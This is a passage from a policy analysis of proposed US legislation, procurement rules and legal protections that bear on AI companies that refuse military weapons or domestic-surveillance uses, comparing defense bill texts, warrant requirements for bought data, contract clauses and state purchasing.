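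The Senate text would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The text would also ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But it endorses the military's use of autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

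The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, and the new policy would have to include ways to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack.

Neither version had become law by mid-October. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, with an unrelated and divisive voter registration bill attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats were protesting against a military conflict that Congress had not authorised, according to Legis1. The Senate's bill had still passed only in committee on October 15, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.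 The delay has little to do with AI, and recent defense bills have usually become law in December.

If the Senate text became law, it would partly answer Anthropic's complaint that current models are too unreliable for such weapons. A model that failed the tests could not be used, whoever made it, so a lab would lose nothing by refusing to supply it. But a weapon that passed could still choose and attack targets on its own. A lab with Anthropic's ban would still be refusing a lawful use, and officials could add that Congress had decided which safeguards were enough. A weak law could therefore leave a strict lab worse off than no law.

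NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the Senate bill does not specify what human judgment would look like. That omission is defensible because a warship's missile defenses and a drone hunting for radar need different kinds of supervision, and a single detailed rule would probably be wrong for one of them. The requirements for manual control and target records are also specific enough for an inspector to check. Testing is a bigger worry because the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

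A detailed law could also go out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that it expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review it. An expiry date would suit a limit based on reliability, since even Amodei expects the case for such a limit to change as models improve, but a lab could not then count on the limit lasting.

Rules about weapons may also fail to cover the software in which militaries mostly use language models. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. A House subcommittee is interested in AI used for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Controls on those uses would cover more than Anthropic's own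 restriction, which does not apply when a person approves each strike.

### The stricter bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, less than three weeks after Trump's order against Anthropic. Her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), describes the bill as a ban on the Pentagon using autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". The bill is less strict than that. Responsible Statecraft gives the wording as "without appropriate levels of human judgment", the same phrase the directive uses, and the defense secretary could waive the ban in writing, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). The congress.wiki record shows no progress since she introduced the bill.

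Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act comes closer to Anthropic's position. It would bar the Pentagon from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. No other lawmaker had joined the bill when she announced it in June, and her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). The Senate draft included some of her provisions, but evidently not the ban on most autonomous weapons.

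The Pentagon insists that it already complies with the limits in Slotkin's bill, and its spokesperson Sean Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans "illegal", according to Newswav. If the Pentagon does comply, the bill would require very little change now, and it would also bind a future secretary who thought differently. Contrary to what Parnell's answer on surveillance implies, existing law doesn't forbid everything people are worried about, because agencies can still buy data and have a model analyse it.

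### AI surveillance and the data agencies can buy

Slotkin's bill would also stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor Americans without a legal basis specific to the individual, according to congress.wiki. An intelligence analyst with a court order for one suspect's phone records could have a model search them, but she could not have it build profiles of everyone whose phone was near a protest, even if the Pentagon had bought the location data legally. This rule is very close to Anthropic's first restriction, and it would apply to every supplier.

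It would apply only to the Pentagon, however. In 2025 Anthropic turned away contractors working for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The measure would not cover those agencies, so a lab that refused them would still be refusing lawful work.

In March, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was also writing a bill on AI in warfare and surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). He had introduced it by the summer. But the text the Senate committee adopted is less specific about protecting Americans from surveillance than the other Democratic bills are, Liang notes. Lawmakers thus agreed more on the weapons restriction than on surveillance. Anthropic's argument for the weapons restriction depends on today's technology, while its argument on surveillance depends on a gap in the law.

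In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not cover records they can buy from commercial data brokers.

The best-known attempt to change this is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying such records from brokers. Its sponsors were Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Senator Rand Paul and Representative Warren Davidson. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it and it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

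This approach has the advantage of not mentioning AI. An agency would need a warrant to get the data whether its model came from Anthropic, Google or its own programmers. The requirement would also cover open-weight models, which a supplier's contract terms can't control in practice.

The Biden administration opposed the bill, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same records, so China could study Americans' movements while the FBI could not. But the Fourth Amendment exists because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. If foreign purchases are the concern, Congress can restrict what brokers sell abroad.

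A purchase ban would not cover records the government already holds, such as tax returns, visa files and licence-plate camera images, and a model could still combine those. The ban would therefore work best alongside a limit on use like Slotkin's, extended to civilian agencies.

### Contract rules

Current purchasing rules mostly make refusal more expensive. Hegseth's January memorandum on "any lawful use" applies to every supplier, as a statute would, but it requires them to give up their usage limits. A lab that insists on a limit is excluded before bidding starts, unless officials make an exception, as they did for OpenAI's surveillance clause. The memorandum is only an instruction, so a new secretary could withdraw it in a day and Congress could override it.

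GSA's March draft of the civilian rules, which included a licence for any lawful purpose, would also have overridden the seller's commercial terms, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though it had only clicked "accept" on that developer's standard terms.

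GSA dropped the broad licence in June after contractors commented, but the revised draft still imposed "substantial obligations" on them, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Contractors succeeded where Anthropic had failed, probably because many companies shared the complaint and none was in a public fight with the agency.

In April, the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors and so wants lighter rules, proposed applying GSA's clause only to core uses of AI, where the system makes decisions or produces the work the government is paying for. The clause would not apply to supporting uses or to incidental ones, such as a feature inside ordinary office software. Alternatively, agencies could add terms order by order.

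Setting terms for each order would help a lab with narrow limits, because most agencies don't need what it refuses. Veterans Affairs could buy a tool for summarising medical files and accept a ban on mass surveillance without giving anything up. The usual objection is that officials would have to negotiate uses with every supplier, which is slow and leaves staff unsure which rules apply to which model. The government could reduce this problem by negotiating a few standard clauses with the whole industry and letting each agency pick from them. "Mass domestic surveillance" would then have one definition across the government, and lawyers would not have to interpret each company's version.

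Standard clauses would remove the competitive problem only if they were mandatory. If an agency can choose a contract without the surveillance clause, a rival can still win by offering one. An optional clause would still have some value, because an agency that wanted the limit could ask for it, and an official could agree to it without appearing to let one company dictate terms.

Congress has already told the Pentagon to write department-wide guidelines for evaluating the AI models it may buy, with a common assessment framework due in June 2027. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to make sure the department applies its standards uniformly to all developers, "not reactively". The framework could include standard terms, but the deadline is a long way off given that new models appear every few months.

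More openness would help too. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If the reports covered contract terms, Congress could at least see whether the Pentagon had granted one lab a limit it refused another.

### Protecting a company that refuses

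Neither Liang nor Basumallik et al. mention any protection for suppliers in their accounts of the two defense bills, but the lawsuits suggest several fairly simple changes.

Congress could narrow Section 4713 to covert or hostile acts by adding a few words to the definition, which would write Judge Henderson's reading into the statute. A supplier that openly refused a contract term could then lose the contract but could not be designated a security risk for that alone. A product can still endanger soldiers even if its maker means no harm, and the America First Policy Institute's argument for the designation rests on that point. But the Pentagon can avoid such a product by requiring in each new contract that any AI model, including a subcontractor's, come without certain restrictions. This is slower than a designation, but it describes the problem accurately, without suggesting to a bank or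 a hospital that the supplier is dangerous.

Congress could also allow the secretary to skip Section 4713's notice period only if the agency immediately stops using the product. Hegseth could not have met that condition, because the military kept using Claude. The strongest reason for an exception is that advance notice might give a real saboteur time to do damage. Under this rule, the agency could still deal with a saboteur by switching the product off that day and holding the hearing afterwards.

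GSA's June draft is a milder model. According to Crowell & Moring, it required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

Congress could tighten the duty to consider milder measures by requiring a written reason for rejecting each one, and could bar the official who negotiated the contract from writing the risk assessment. These are probably the weakest of the protections, because a determined official can always produce reasons and judges tend to defer to the military. But the second rule would have given Anthropic an independent assessor, who might have asked the company whether it could really switch Claude off.

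A last protection would bar agencies from restricting a contractor's unrelated business with a supplier because of the supplier's terms. No statute authorised Hegseth's order imposing such a restriction, so in one sense the ban already exists. A new law would mainly add remedies, such as automatically suspending such an order while a court considered it and letting the supplier claim damages for customers it lost in the meantime.

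If the law banned retaliation, every company that lost a contract could claim it, and agencies could spend years in court. Congress could avoid most of these lawsuits by applying the ban only to orders and announcements aimed at third parties. A court could then rule on the text of the order or announcement without having to determine officials' motives. The law would also have to cover the Defense Production Act, because an official could otherwise threaten to compel a company instead of excluding it.

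### States and allied governments as customers

States and foreign governments can reward restraint without waiting for Congress, but they have less money to offer than the headlines about California's deal with Anthropic suggest. If, hypothetically, all 50 states each spent an extra $30 million a year on Claude, the total would be $1.5 billion, less than the several billion dollars a year Anthropic had hoped to get from the public sector within five years. California is also buying at half price.

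US law also limits how a state can use its purchases. A state may generally choose its suppliers like any other customer, but the Supreme Court has struck down purchasing rules that punish companies for what they do outside their dealings with the state. In Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986), it struck down Wisconsin's ban on buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law. In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal foreign policy. A state that gave preference to labs because they had refused the Pentagon would risk a similar lawsuit.

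A state would be much safer setting limits on its own use of AI, for example by forbidding its police to run bulk analysis of purchased data. Any lab that accepted those terms could bid for its contracts. This would reward labs for being willing to work within limits, but OpenAI or Google could accept the state's terms and still sell to the Pentagon on looser terms.

Congress might also try again to override state AI laws. Basumallik and colleagues note that the defense bill could include such a measure, which lawmakers dropped from the previous year's bill shortly before it passed. Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws proposed exempting states' rules for their own purchases, so those rules may survive even if other state AI laws are overridden.

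Allied governments have bigger budgets, but Anthropic's surveillance restriction protects only Americans, so a British or German ministry has no reason to pay extra for it. An ally would have to ask for a version that covered its own citizens and trust that Washington would not cut off the supply with another order like the one in June. The weapons restriction appeals more clearly to a government that wants a person to choose each target. But some allies, particularly those that fear Russian jamming, want autonomous weapons as much as the Pentagon does.

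### How the tools compare

| Tool | Removes the punishment? | Raises the reward? | Same limit for all suppliers? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defense bill's weapons rules | No | No | Yes, but weapons that pass review remain legal | Passed only in committee by mid-October 2026 |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | No | No | Yes, within the Pentagon | No progress since March 2026 |
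| Ban on buying data without a warrant | No | No | Yes, for the data it covers | Passed the House in 2024, then lapsed |
| Standard contract clauses | Partly, by making limits routine | Slightly | Only if mandatory | Contractors have proposed versions |
| Narrower supply-chain law, with notice and damages | Yes | No | No | An idea that would need a new statute |
| State and allied purchasing | No | Yes | No | Possible now |

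Even if Congress had enacted every protection against retaliation before 2026, Hegseth could have ended Anthropic's contract on February 27, and OpenAI could have signed its own that evening. As in the two-lab game, refusing alone would have left a lab worse off than signing. Protection from punishment lets a lab survive a refusal, but it gives a rival no reason to refuse too, and the government still gets the use that the lab objected to.

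A legal ban also changes the rival's choice. If no agency may run bulk surveillance of Americans, no lab can win a contract for it, and the labs compete for the remaining work on price and quality. The government also can't get around the ban by turning to another supplier or an open-weight model. The lab loses any goodwill it earned by being stricter than its rivals, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this goodwill is worth fairly little.

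Labs would still need protection after such a ban, because no statute will match a lab's limits exactly. Under the Senate's weapons text, for example, Anthropic would still be refusing something legal, and it would need the narrower version of Section 4713 to keep the government from designating it a security risk again for doing so.

A ban on buying data without a warrant looks like the most useful single change. It addresses the clearest gap in the law, a majority of the House has voted for it before, and it wouldn't take away anything the Pentagon says it wants. Narrowing Section 4713 would require the government to give up even less, but the president, who has just used that statute against Anthropic, would have to sign the change, or Congress would have to override his veto.
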